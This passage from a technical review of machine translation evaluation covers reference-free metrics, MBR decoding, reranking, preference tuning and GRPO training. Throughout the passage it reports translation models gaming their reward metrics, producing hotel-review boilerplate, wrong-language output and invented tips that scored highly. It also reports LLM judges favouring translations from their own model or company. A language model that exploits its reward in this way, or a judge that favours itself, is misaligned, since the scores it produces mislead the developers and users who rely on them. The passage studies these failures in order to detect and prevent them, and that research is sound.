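To test for favouritism, Deutsch and colleagues used each metric's highest-scoring outputs as references and scored the WMT systems against them. The resulting scores correlated with the metrics' own scores at 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. These correlations are weaker evidence of favouritism than they seem, because any two sensible metrics will agree when some systems are much better than others. Deutsch and colleagues also cite an earlier study of Prism-src that found no sign that similarity to the metric's model had distorted the rankings.

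A metric may penalise better translations. Prism-src, for example, scored the German–English human reference below all but one of the machine systems. COMET-QE had this problem much less, perhaps because its training data also included human scores for human translations. However, a human reference isn't always the best translation.

Deutsch and colleagues concluded that reference-free metrics shouldn't be used to measure progress in translation. Four years later, reference-free LLM judges beat COMET-22 and chrF at WMT26. A metric that can be treated as a second translation system can still be a good judge. If it understands both languages much better than the systems it evaluates, the translations it favours are a reasonable standard, and it may detect mistakes in translations it couldn't have produced. The objection becomes serious when systems catch up with the judge, or when someone optimises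 them for its score. Tests of agreement on ordinary translations don't cover systems optimised in this way.

Separately, some LLM judges favour translations by their own model or by others from the same company. In *DiscoX* (2025), OpenAI's o3 ranked its own translations first where human experts placed them third, but Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such bias. *M-GATE* (2026) compared judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found a small preference for their own company's models, nearly all of it in Google's judge. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that the bias grows in low-resource languages, where a model relies on a few habitual phrasings that make its output easy to recognise. *FiRE* (2026) suggests that a model may also become familiar with its own style during later stages of training.

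*MITRA-Swarm* (2026) reports a much larger effect. In all 12 conditions, the judge inside its translation system scored the output 1.9 to 6.8 MQM points higher than a separate judge did. The paper calls this self-preference. But a judge that helps choose the output will overrate it even without favouritism, as the calculation with 20 candidates shows, and one judge may be more lenient than the other. Whatever the cause, developers shouldn't report scores from the judge that shaped the translations.

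### The same search with and without a reference

Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, used a more aggressive search that could build translations no system had produced. For each of 150 Czech sentences, they started with 40 English translations, then repeatedly recombined the highest-scoring ones and added, removed or replaced words at random. After 300 rounds, they checked the results with UniTE, a learned metric not used in the search. The starting translations averaged 0.300 on UniTE.

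| Score maximised | Uses a reference? | Average UniTE score afterwards | Sentences that gained on the maximised score but lost on UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | Yes | 0.474 | 38% |
| BLEU | Yes | −0.249 | 75% |
| COMET-QE | No | −0.326 | 95% |

Maximising COMET-QE, which uses no reference, turned "Model was killed by chef" into "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier". Maximising COMET with a reference also produced some invented names, but far fewer.

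The comparison somewhat favours reference-based metrics, because UniTE used the same reference as the search. UniTE and COMET also started from the same language model and probably share some errors. But BLEU also used the reference and did almost as badly as COMET-QE, so having a reference isn't enough if the metric doesn't measure the right things about it.

### A hotel review for every source

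A learned metric can even take a reference as input and largely ignore it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, discovered this by training translation models to raise various metrics. They trained ordinary models for English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish, then continued with minimum risk training. For each source sentence x the model generated 12 candidates ŷ, the metric compared them with the reference y, and training reduced the expected loss

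risk = Σ P(ŷ | x) × Δ(ŷ, y)

P is the probability the model gives a candidate, and Δ is larger for candidates with lower metric scores. Training therefore makes high-scoring candidates more probable. The table shows how the English–German scores had changed by the time each maximised metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

| Metric maximised | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
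|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +1% | +5% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +13% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19% | −32% | −12% | +3% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +22% | −39% | −15% | −4% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore, source only | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

The model trained on BLEURT had almost stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same garbled German text praising a hotel's location and staff, and for another 386 it produced a nearly identical one. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

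Yan and colleagues trace the text to the English–German training data, which contains many hotel reviews. The reviews made such sentences easy for the model to produce, and BLEURT's high scores then led it to produce them. The researchers suspect that BLEURT's own training data had a similar bias.

The collapse depended on the target language. Maximising BLEURT cut BLEU by 97% for translation from English into Chinese and by 51% from English into Finnish. For translation into English, BLEU fell by only 1% to 7%, and COMET and UniTE scores rose. Testing BLEURT only on translation into English would therefore not have revealed the problem.

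BARTScore, which measures a text's probability under a language model, failed both with and without a reference. It used only the source for translation out of English and only the reference for translation into English. Training collapsed in all six directions except Finnish–English. The German–English model often produced little but "Mallorca!" repeated. Another version, which measured how probable the reference was given the candidate, let the model add a meaningless ending to a correct translation without lowering its score.

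Training on BERTScore, COMET or UniTE didn't cause collapse in any of the six translation directions. Neither did training on BLEU, but this proves little because the researchers had already selected the starting models by BLEU, and training hardly changed them. Including the source didn't make UniTE noticeably safer. BLEU fell after training on COMET or UniTE, which could mean either that the translations were good but worded differently from the reference, or that their quality fell. Nobody rated the output by hand, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that metrics may share flaws that this method can't reveal.

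Two changes each prevented the collapse. The first added ordinary translation training, which rewards the exact words of the reference. The second combined BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, which made the output as varied as the human references again. A bad translation then had to score well on two different metrics at once to be rewarded.

### What a reference rules out

Developers can't directly maximise a test score that depends on a reference they can't see. With a reference-free metric they can, because anyone with the source text can run the metric on every candidate translation before submitting one. A reference doesn't prevent this during training, because the system learns from references it has been given, as in the BLEURT experiment.

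If a metric really depends on the reference, no single text can score well for every source. This is true of BLEU and chrF because they count shared words and characters, but it may not hold for a learned metric. BLEU dropped to zero as soon as hotel reviews replaced the translations. A developer can test a learned metric by scoring the trained system's output against the wrong references. If the scores stay high, they don't depend on whether the content matches. Counting repeated outputs is an even easier check. Testing the metric on ordinary unrelated sentences beforehand may not be enough, because such a sample is likely to miss a text like the hotel review.

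In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, a reference barely helped Gemini 3 Flash judge translations, but nobody had optimised those translations to raise its scores. A reference could matter more when translations have been optimised that way.

Even a good reference doesn't stop the inflation in the first calculation. If it halves the metric's typical error, the true quality of the highest-scoring of 20 candidates rises from 1.32 to 1.67, but its score is still 2.09. A system can also still exploit smaller weaknesses, such as a metric that barely penalises a wrong number. A second metric that uses the same reference may well miss the same mistake.

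## Choosing the highest-scoring translation from several candidates

Two common ways to choose the highest-scoring candidate are reranking, which uses a reference-free metric, and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which uses a reference-based metric. MBR decoding needs no human reference because the candidates serve as references for one another.

### How the two methods work

Call the source x and the candidates y₁ to y_N. Reranking keeps the candidate y with the highest value of

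QE(x, y)

where QE is the reference-free metric. MBR decoding keeps the candidate with the highest value of

(1/N) × [u(x, y, y₁) + u(x, y, y₂) + … + u(x, y, y_N)]

Here u(x, y, yⱼ) is the score that a reference-based metric gives y when yⱼ is the reference. BLEU and chrF ignore x.

If the model usually translates well, its candidates should resemble translations that people might write. A candidate's average score against the other candidates is then a fair estimate of its score against an unseen human reference. Anyone can therefore raise a system's COMET score on new text by choosing the candidate with the highest average, so hiding the reference gives less protection against gaming than it seems to.

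Suppose a model translates "Non parliamo italiano" in three ways. The reference-free scores below are invented, but the chrF scores are real and were computed without final punctuation.

| Candidate | Reference-free score | chrF against "We don't speak Italian" | chrF against "I don't speak Spanish" | chrF against "None of us speaks Italian" | MBR average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We don't speak Italian" | 0.81 | – | 52 | 40 | 46 |
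| "I don't speak Spanish" | 0.62 | 50 | – | 21 | 36 |
| "None of us speaks Italian" | 0.84 | 43 | 24 | – | 33 |

Reranking picks "None of us speaks Italian" and MBR picks "We don't speak Italian", which are both correct. The MBR winner is the candidate most like the other two. (The formula also scores each candidate against itself, but that adds the same amount to every total here, so the table leaves it out.)

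If "We don't speak Spanish" replaces "None of us speaks Italian", the new candidate wins with an average of 76, "I don't speak Spanish" gets 69, and the correct translation comes last with 56. The correct translation loses because the other two candidates share a mistake, which makes them more similar to each other. Reranking avoids this problem because it scores each candidate separately, but a single inaccurate score can decide the result. If the metric gave "I don't speak Spanish" 0.90, that candidate would win regardless of the wording of the others.

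For N candidates, reranking needs N metric scores and MBR needs N², so 100 candidates take 100 scores with reranking and 10,000 with MBR. A common compromise is to rerank first and run MBR on a shortlist. With 128 candidates and a shortlist of 32, MBR needs 1,024 scores instead of 16,384. With COMET, the program can also encode each text once and reuse its vector, so only the small final network has to run for every pair. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used this shortcut for its experiments.

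### Early tests with human judges

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, were the first to use learned metrics for MBR. They compared it with beam search, the usual method at the time, which looks for the translation that the model considers most probable. For MBR they generated 1,000 candidates per sentence. Professional translators then marked the errors, with these results for English–German:

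| Method | BLEU | BLEURT (newer version) | MQM penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with sentence-level BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

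MBR with BLEURT cut the penalty by 18% to 23%, even though BLEU fell by as much as 9 points. So a drop in BLEU or chrF after selection doesn't prove that the translations got worse. With the newer BLEURT, the penalty for German–English also fell, from 0.35 to 0.27, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The method depended on a good translation model. With the larger model, MBR raised professional translators' ratings from 4.47 to 4.67 on a scale from 0 to 6. With a model a quarter of the size, it lowered their ratings from 4.31 to 3.55, even though the BLEURT score rose from 69.7 to 70.5.

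Reranking the larger model's candidates with two versions of COMET-QE lowered the ratings to 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR avoids such candidates because they are unlike the rest, a safeguard that reranking lacks.

Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, tested both methods on four datasets. They also tried a combined reranker, which adds up four reference-free metrics and the translation model's own log-probability:

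score(y) = w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y) + … + w₅f₅(y)

The weights w were chosen to give the highest COMET score on separate texts that had references. People rated the translations from 1 to 5.

| Method | English–German, large model | English–Russian, large model | English–German, small model | English–French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE alone | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
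| Combined reranker | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Combined reranker, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.09 |

Reranking with COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score but lowered the human rating on all four datasets. For English–Russian, COMET rose from 0.536 to 0.621, while the number of critical errors annotators found rose from 49 to 80. The combined reranker got higher human ratings than beam search on all four datasets, but the differences were significant only for the small models. When annotators marked individual errors in the large models' translations, both the combined reranker and the two-stage method were significantly better than beam search for English–Russian, but neither was for English–German.

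### Which candidates, and how many

A model writes a translation one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Plain sampling draws from all of them. Most are very unlikely individually, but there are thousands of them. In an example from *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023), only five tokens had a probability of at least 2%. All the others together had 21.4%, so plain sampling would pick one of them about a fifth of the time.

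Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 90%. Both can keep very unlikely tokens. Epsilon sampling removes every token below a fixed probability. Temperature separately controls how often the less likely of the remaining tokens appear.

The researchers generated 1,024 candidates with each method and chose between them using MBR with BLEURT. These are some of the English–German results:

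| Sampling method | BLEURT | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, temperature 1 | 78.6 | 1.04 |
| Top-k, 10 tokens | 79.0 | 1.13 |
| Plain sampling | 78.9 | 1.16 |
| Nucleus, 90%, temperature 1.5 | 78.9 | 1.25 |
| Epsilon, temperature 2 | 79.6 | 1.26 |
| No selection (beam search) | 74.4 | 1.36 |

Epsilon sampling at temperature 1 had the lowest human penalty in all four translation directions tested, but in this table it has the lowest BLEURT score of the five sampling methods. Raising the temperature to 2 produces more unusual candidates, which raises the BLEURT score by a point and the human penalty by a fifth. A developer who tuned the temperature by BLEURT alone would therefore have picked the worst of these settings by human judgment.

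More candidates take more computation to generate and score. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, generated 1,024 candidates for each of 960 English sentences in three target languages. With 128 candidates, about 60% of the sentences reached at least 95% of the improvement they got with all 1,024. The researchers used COMET both to choose the MBR translations and to measure the improvement, so readers may notice even less difference between using 128 candidates and using 1,024.

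It is easier to predict which sentences will benefit than how many candidates they need. The model's uncertainty about each next token correlated at 0.57 to 0.69 with a sentence's total MBR gain, but only at 0.13 to 0.23 with the number of candidates needed to get most of that gain. For MBR, differences in meaning among the existing candidates were the best sign that more would help. A system could start with eight candidates and generate more only when those differ in meaning. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues didn't test whether this beats giving every sentence the same number of candidates with the same total compute.

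Candidates can also build on one another. In the UvA-MT system, the model tries to improve its previous translation, seven times in a row. With GPT-4o mini and a small number of candidates, Wu and colleagues report higher COMET and MetricX scores from this method than from independent sampling. CometKiwi chose the winners in both cases, so some of the difference may come from errors it shares with COMET and MetricX.

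### Wrong numbers and names

Choosing among many candidates also exposes a metric's weaknesses, and Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR to look for them. They generated 100 candidates for each German or English sentence and read the ones chosen with COMET. For a German sentence saying that a musician called Green left a band in 1970, MBR with COMET chose a translation that gave the year as 1980. In another translation, "President Tebboune" became "Präsident Tebboene". Most of the candidates had the right numbers and names, so the errors came from choosing with COMET rather than from the translation model.

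They then checked every number that a program had flagged in the chosen translations. Genuine errors affected 4.4% of the numbers when the translations were chosen with BLEU, 4.6% with a version of chrF, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET model, and 16.6% with a 2021 model trained on MQM scores.

To measure this weakness directly, the researchers changed one character in a correct translation and recorded how far its average COMET score against the 100 candidates fell. For German–English, replacing a letter in an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.270, while replacing a digit in a number lowered it by 0.024. Using poor candidates as references might have caused this difference, so they repeated the test on beam-search translations with two human references. The noun error then lowered the score by 0.410 and the digit error by 0.041, again a ratio of about ten to one. COMET therefore under-penalises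 wrong numbers in ordinary evaluation too, though this matters more when it is used to select translations.

The researchers added about 61,000 examples with damaged numbers or names to COMET's training data, lowered the scores of those examples, and retrained the model. Translations chosen with the retrained model had fewer wrong numbers, but those into German still had more than translations chosen with BLEU or chrF. The retrained model also still gave too little weight to a replaced digit.

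### One metric or several

The early gains came from translation models that made more mistakes than current ones. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, generating 128 candidates for each source text in 14 language pairs. It compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

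MBR with MetricX cut the average MetricX penalty from 1.58 to 0.66. Scores on related metrics also improved, including the largest xCOMET (from 82.3 to 85.5) and the largest CometKiwi (from 76.8 to 79.0), but chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3. Many developers would have concluded from the other learned metrics that the translations were better.

When human annotators marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, no single metric, whether used in MBR or reranking, gave generally better translations than greedy decoding. Some combinations of metric and method were significantly worse, including MBR with MetricX for Chinese–English and reranking with MetricX's reference-free version for English–Malayalam.

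The largest losses were in accuracy. On Chinese–English user reviews, MBR with MetricX cut the fluency penalty from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy penalty from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example, the Chinese text means that the seller hasn't shipped an item yet but can that afternoon. The greedy translation was clumsy but correct, while selecting with MetricX or xCOMET gave a smooth translation that said the seller didn't have the item in stock.

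Kovacs and colleagues offer two explanations. MetricX didn't use the source in this test, so a fluent mistake that appears in many candidates can be chosen, as "We don't speak Spanish" was in the example above. Language models also write fluently already, so selection has less room to improve style and can easily do more harm than good.

Combining metrics worked better. The program ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. In the seller example, CometKiwi and COMET-22 scored the out-of-stock translation lower than the greedy one, so the combined ranking chose a correct translation. The best combination mixed learned and lexical metrics. Annotators rated its translations significantly better overall than those from greedy decoding, and it came first in five of the six language pairs. Only one person rated each translation, but the same person rated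 every version of a given source, so differences in annotators' strictness can't explain the result.

Combining metrics improves the choice of translation but doesn't make the scores trustworthy. The combinations still did best on the metrics they contained. They also did well on some metrics they didn't contain, which suggests a real improvement, but MBR with MetricX alone had done that too. The human ratings are stronger evidence that the choice improved.

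### When the same metric selects and evaluates

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. They measured it with Tower-v2, a translation model from Unbabel, on WMT's 2023 test sets for English to and from German and Chinese. The 7-billion-parameter version generated 20 candidates by epsilon sampling, and four metrics took turns choosing by MBR. The effect was strongest for English–Chinese:

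| Method | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

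Compared with greedy decoding, MBR with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48 and BLEURT slightly. MBR with BLEURT raised BLEURT by 1.44 points and lowered COMET a little. CometKiwi and MetricX improved in both cases. Because COMET and BLEURT each rose only when used to choose the translations, we can't tell from these scores which translations are best.

BLEURT and COMET agreed more in the other three directions, where MBR with either one also raised the other. For example, MBR with COMET raised BLEURT from 71.87 to 72.86 for English–German. The English–Chinese pattern was much the same with 50 candidates, or with the 70-billion-parameter Tower, except that BLEURT barely changed.

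The averages hide large differences between segments. As a check, Pombal and colleagues compared the two Tower models' greedy translations, which no metric had influenced. COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better in more than 70% of segments. When they compared MBR with COMET against greedy decoding, the metrics still agreed in about 63% of segments, but in roughly 33% COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Between ordinary systems, a COMET difference that large normally means that people almost always prefer the higher-scoring one.

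A fall in chrF alone is weak evidence, since MBR with BLEURT lowered BLEU in 2021 but translators preferred the result. The comparison with human scores is therefore more important. It used English–Chinese translations from WMT 2024 by the larger Tower, whose output had been selected with COMET, and by GPT-4, which people had ranked first. The researchers compared each with four systems that hadn't used COMET. Relative to GPT-4, Tower had a larger COMET advantage than its human scores justified. Tower and GPT-4 differ in many other ways, so selection with COMET may not be the whole cause.

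WMT's official results support this. Automatic metrics ranked Tower first in every language pair it entered that year, but human judges didn't rank it first in all of them. The organisers' automatic ranking used MetricX and CometKiwi instead of COMET, so switching to a related metric didn't solve the problem. Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MINTADJUST, which estimates the inflated score from other metrics.

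LLM judges had the same problem. For Chinese–English, MBR with Prometheus 2, a small open judge, raised the average Prometheus 2 rating from 3.54 to 4.06 on a five-point scale, but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Using InstructScore as the judge gave a similar result. Both are much weaker than current LLM judges, so the size of the effect may be different with current ones.

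### Filtering training data

A metric can also influence translations more indirectly, when it is used to select a model's training data. From 10 million pairs of sentences and their translations, Pombal and colleagues selected the 80,000 that scored highest on each of three reference-free metrics. They then trained the same 2-billion-parameter model on each selection and on a random one. The selections overlapped by about 3% at most. The table shows the results for English–Chinese.

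| Training data chosen by | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET, no reference | MetricX, no reference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 24.36 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on the data that metric had selected. But nearly all the scores were higher than with random data, including chrF for two of the three selections, so most of the improvement is probably real.

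The bias was also weaker in the other three translation directions, where the model trained on data selected with CometKiwi scored best on all three reference-free metrics, even though xCOMET and MetricX had been used to select data for competing models. For English–German, the model trained on xCOMET's selection scored worse on most metrics than the one trained on random data, with a COMET score of 65.46 compared with 69.34. Nobody rated these translations by hand. Still, filtering seems much less risky than MBR, probably because the metric doesn't select the final output and the model has to learn from whole, existing translations.

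### Comparing candidates with one another

CometKiwi and MetricX score each candidate separately, which works badly when all the candidates are good. Wu and colleagues instead ask a language model which of two translations is better. The model compares every pair twice, with the order swapped, because language models sometimes favour whichever translation comes first. The method then picks the candidate with the most wins minus losses. MBR also compares every pair, but here the model reads the source too and doesn't have to treat either candidate as correct.

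They tested the method on human-scored translations from WMT's 2025 evaluation, with about 200 texts for each language pair and eight systems' translations of each text. The table gives Kendall's τ (multiplied by 100) between each judge's ranking and the human ranking, and how often the judge's top-ranked translation also had the best human score.

| Judge | τ, English–Chinese | τ, English–Russian | Picked the best, English–Chinese | Picked the best, English–Russian |
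|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, in pairs | 22.4 | 30.6 | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4, in pairs | 20.8 | 30.8 | 19.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, in pairs | 16.7 | 22.4 | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| MetricX-24, largest | 2.3 | 6.4 | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 15.2% | 11.0% |

Random guessing would pick the best of eight translations 12.5% of the time. The older metrics did barely better, which helps explain why reranking with them does so little for strong systems. Comparing translations in pairs was clearly better for ranking all eight. Selection only requires picking the best one, and there the advantage of comparing in pairs was large for Russian but only about 2 percentage points over MetricX for Chinese.

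The test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from comparing in pairs, because Wu and colleagues didn't also have Gemini or GPT score the same translations one at a time. Strong LLM judges had already outperformed CometKiwi at WMT26 by scoring translations individually. Comparing in pairs probably helps, because a judge that would give two good translations the same round score can still pick the better one. The eight translations also came from different systems, and eight translations from one model will usually be more alike and harder to rank.

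Weaker judges are unreliable at comparing two translations. Swapping the order of the translations changed the verdict for 10% to 14% of pairs with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but for about half with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method also takes many judge calls, with 56 needed for eight candidates. The WMT26 entry used eight candidates from each of two models and needed 142 calls per text, even though it compared only each model's winner with the other model's candidates.

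### When selection is worth using

Selection can only help if the candidates differ in quality and the judge scores the better ones higher. It is most promising for a model that often translates well but makes occasional mistakes. A weak model may repeat the same error in most of its candidates, which leads MBR to choose a translation containing that error. A very strong model may leave so little to improve that the metric's errors outweigh the benefit, as happened with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Before adopting selection, a team should have people compare a few hundred selected translations with the model's ordinary output, without knowing which is which.

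For valuable texts with no tight deadline, the best-supported choice is to have a strong LLM judge compare candidates in pairs, ideally one from a different company than the translation model. If that costs too much, averaging the ranks from several different metrics is safer than relying on one. Reranking with COMET-QE or CometKiwi alone is a poor choice, given the falls in human ratings and the near-random choices described above.

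Eight to 20 candidates are enough to start with, and epsilon sampling at a moderate temperature prevents most nonsensical ones. More candidates are worth generating mainly when the first few disagree in meaning. Besides the usual filter for empty and wrong-language output, the program should flag the winning translation for checking if its numbers don't match the source, because a translation with a wrong dose or date can still score well on every metric in this section.

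## Training a translation model to raise its score

Selecting the best of several candidates leaves the translation model unchanged, so every new text requires the extra computation. Training on the metric's scores changes the model so that its first attempt should already score well, but it is riskier because a trained model can drift much further from its original output.

Translation models usually learn first by imitation, through supervised fine-tuning, which makes a given translation of a source text more probable. Imitation does not teach the model which of several translations is better, but a metric can provide that information. Preference tuning uses the metric to compare pairs of existing translations, while reinforcement learning uses it to score translations that the model writes during training.

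### Preference tuning

In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) started with ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. For about 2,000 sentences in each of ten translation directions, they collected the human reference, a translation by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. They scored all three with the largest CometKiwi and the largest xCOMET, neither of which was given a reference. They then made training pairs, with the translation that had the highest average score as the better example and the one that had the lowest as the worse.

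Call the source x, the better translation y₊ and the worse one y₋. P is the probability the model gives a translation, and training reduces

L = −log σ(β × [log P(y₊ | x) − log P(y₋ | x)]) − log P(y₊ | x)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. The first term shrinks as the better translation becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The second trains the model to imitate the better translation. Without it, the model could reduce the loss just by making the worse translation less probable.

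If the log-probabilities are −12 for the better translation and −10 for the worse one, the first term is 0.80 and the second is 12. If training changes the log-probabilities to −9 and −14, the terms fall to 0.47 and 9.

The method, known as CPO, is a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also compares each probability with the original model's and therefore has to run two models. These are the average scores for translation from English:

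| Model | CometKiwi, largest | xCOMET, no reference |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| ALMA, imitating the better translations only | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| ALMA with DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| ALMA with CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 |

Xu and colleagues also used the metrics in the table to choose the training pairs, so they repeated the training with pairs selected using one metric at a time. Each metric gave a slightly higher score to the model trained on pairs selected with it, by 0.44 points for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET. These differences are small compared with the total gains, but the two metrics are related and may share errors. Scores on BLEURT, which is outside the COMET family, also improved.

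"Contrastive Preference Optimization" also argues that metric bias alone can't explain the gain from its method, CPO, because DPO and imitation used the same pairs and didn't raise the scores. This argument is weak, since the failure of those two methods doesn't show whether CPO raised the scores by improving the translations. The human ratings are better evidence. Bilingual raters compared 400 Chinese–English translations before and after CPO. They preferred the new version in 37.5% of cases and the old one in 22.2%, and rated the rest equal. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6.

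CPO left little room for gaming the metrics. It made one pass over about 22,000 pairs and trained 0.1% as many parameters as the model contains. The metrics scored existing translations from three good sources, not new ones that ALMA wrote during training.

The training pairs worked best when even the worse translation was good. Replacing the worse translation with a copy of the better one, with words deleted and swapped, cut the CometKiwi score from 85.74 to 83.13. Metrics are least reliable when both translations are good, so the choice of metric is important.

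### When the reward rose and quality fell

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, trained models on their own translations. In each round, the model generated eight candidates for each of 1,024 sources, then trained on the candidate for each source that a reference-free metric scored highest. The updated model generated the next round's candidates. The researchers ran 10 rounds with Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and 20 with the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages.

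Each model was trained on a high-resource and a low-resource group of languages. With COMET-QE as the reward, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four runs. One source text was a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. COMET-QE scored a correct English translation at 2.84 but a German translation at 4.58. The English translation scored 5.60 when it was followed by five invented tips, such as never drinking alone.

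Such outputs were rare in the early rounds. Once they won a few comparisons, the model learned to write more of them, and they spread quickly later in training. The damage was worst for NLLB on English, Ukrainian and Czech:

| NLLB, average of four directions | COMET, with reference | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the reward | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| After training on COMET-QE | 73.6 | 41.4 |
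| After training on COMET-QE with the repair | 79.3 | 65.9 |

COMET scores rose even though COMET uses a reference and many of the translations were in the wrong language. A developer who trained a model with COMET-QE as the reward and checked it with COMET would have concluded that training had worked.

The repair was a filter that rejected any candidate translation in the wrong language or with a length out of proportion to the source. With the filter, BLEURT rose throughout training in all four runs. It made almost no difference for Llama on the low-resource languages, where the raw reward had caused no trouble. The filter can't catch a fluent but made-up translation of normal length, and it depends on a language-identification program that may not recognise rare languages.

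Professional translators judged the repaired Llama model's translations better than or equal to those of the model it started from in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. These figures include ties, so they show that the training seldom made translations worse, but not how often it improved them.

### Learning from a whole group with GRPO

The method that He and colleagues used learns only from the winner among eight candidates, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) learns from all of them. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to train models for mathematics, and it has since become common in translation research.

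For each source, the model writes a group of translations, and each gets a reward r. GRPO then calculates an advantage for translation k:

A_k = (r_k − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four translations get rewards of −4, −2, −2 and 0, the average is −2 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last translation more probable and the first less probable.

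Clipping and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model both slow the model's changes during training. Clipping removes the incentive to change a translation's probability by more than a set amount, often 20%, in one update.

Comparing translations only within a group cancels any scoring error that is the same across the group. If a learned metric scores all Hindi translations 10 points too low, every reward in a Hindi group falls by 10 and the advantages stay the same.

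Another problem is that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 0.7998, 0.8000 and 0.8002. The differences in the second set are probably noise, but the model learns from them just as strongly. Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to limit this effect. A constant of 0.0001 reduces the second set of advantages to −0.76, 0 and 0.76, which is still more than half their original size, even though the rewards differ by 500 times less than in the first set.

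### What MetricX rewarded

*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to improve translation into languages with few existing translations to learn from. Its method, WALAR, trains on source texts alone. The training used 254,000 sentences covering 1,016 translation directions, with eight outputs per sentence. The initial reward was MetricX-24 in its reference-free mode, with the sign flipped so that 0 is perfect and −25 is the worst score.

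During training they found outputs that MetricX scored far too high:

| Requested translation | What the model wrote | MetricX score |
|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese, on safety in gymnastics | A Korean translation | −2.36 |
| The same | An English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 |
| The same | A Chinese translation, a label, and the same translation again | −2.91 |
| The same | A Chinese translation with an added clause about athletes not having to worry about safety | −2.05 |
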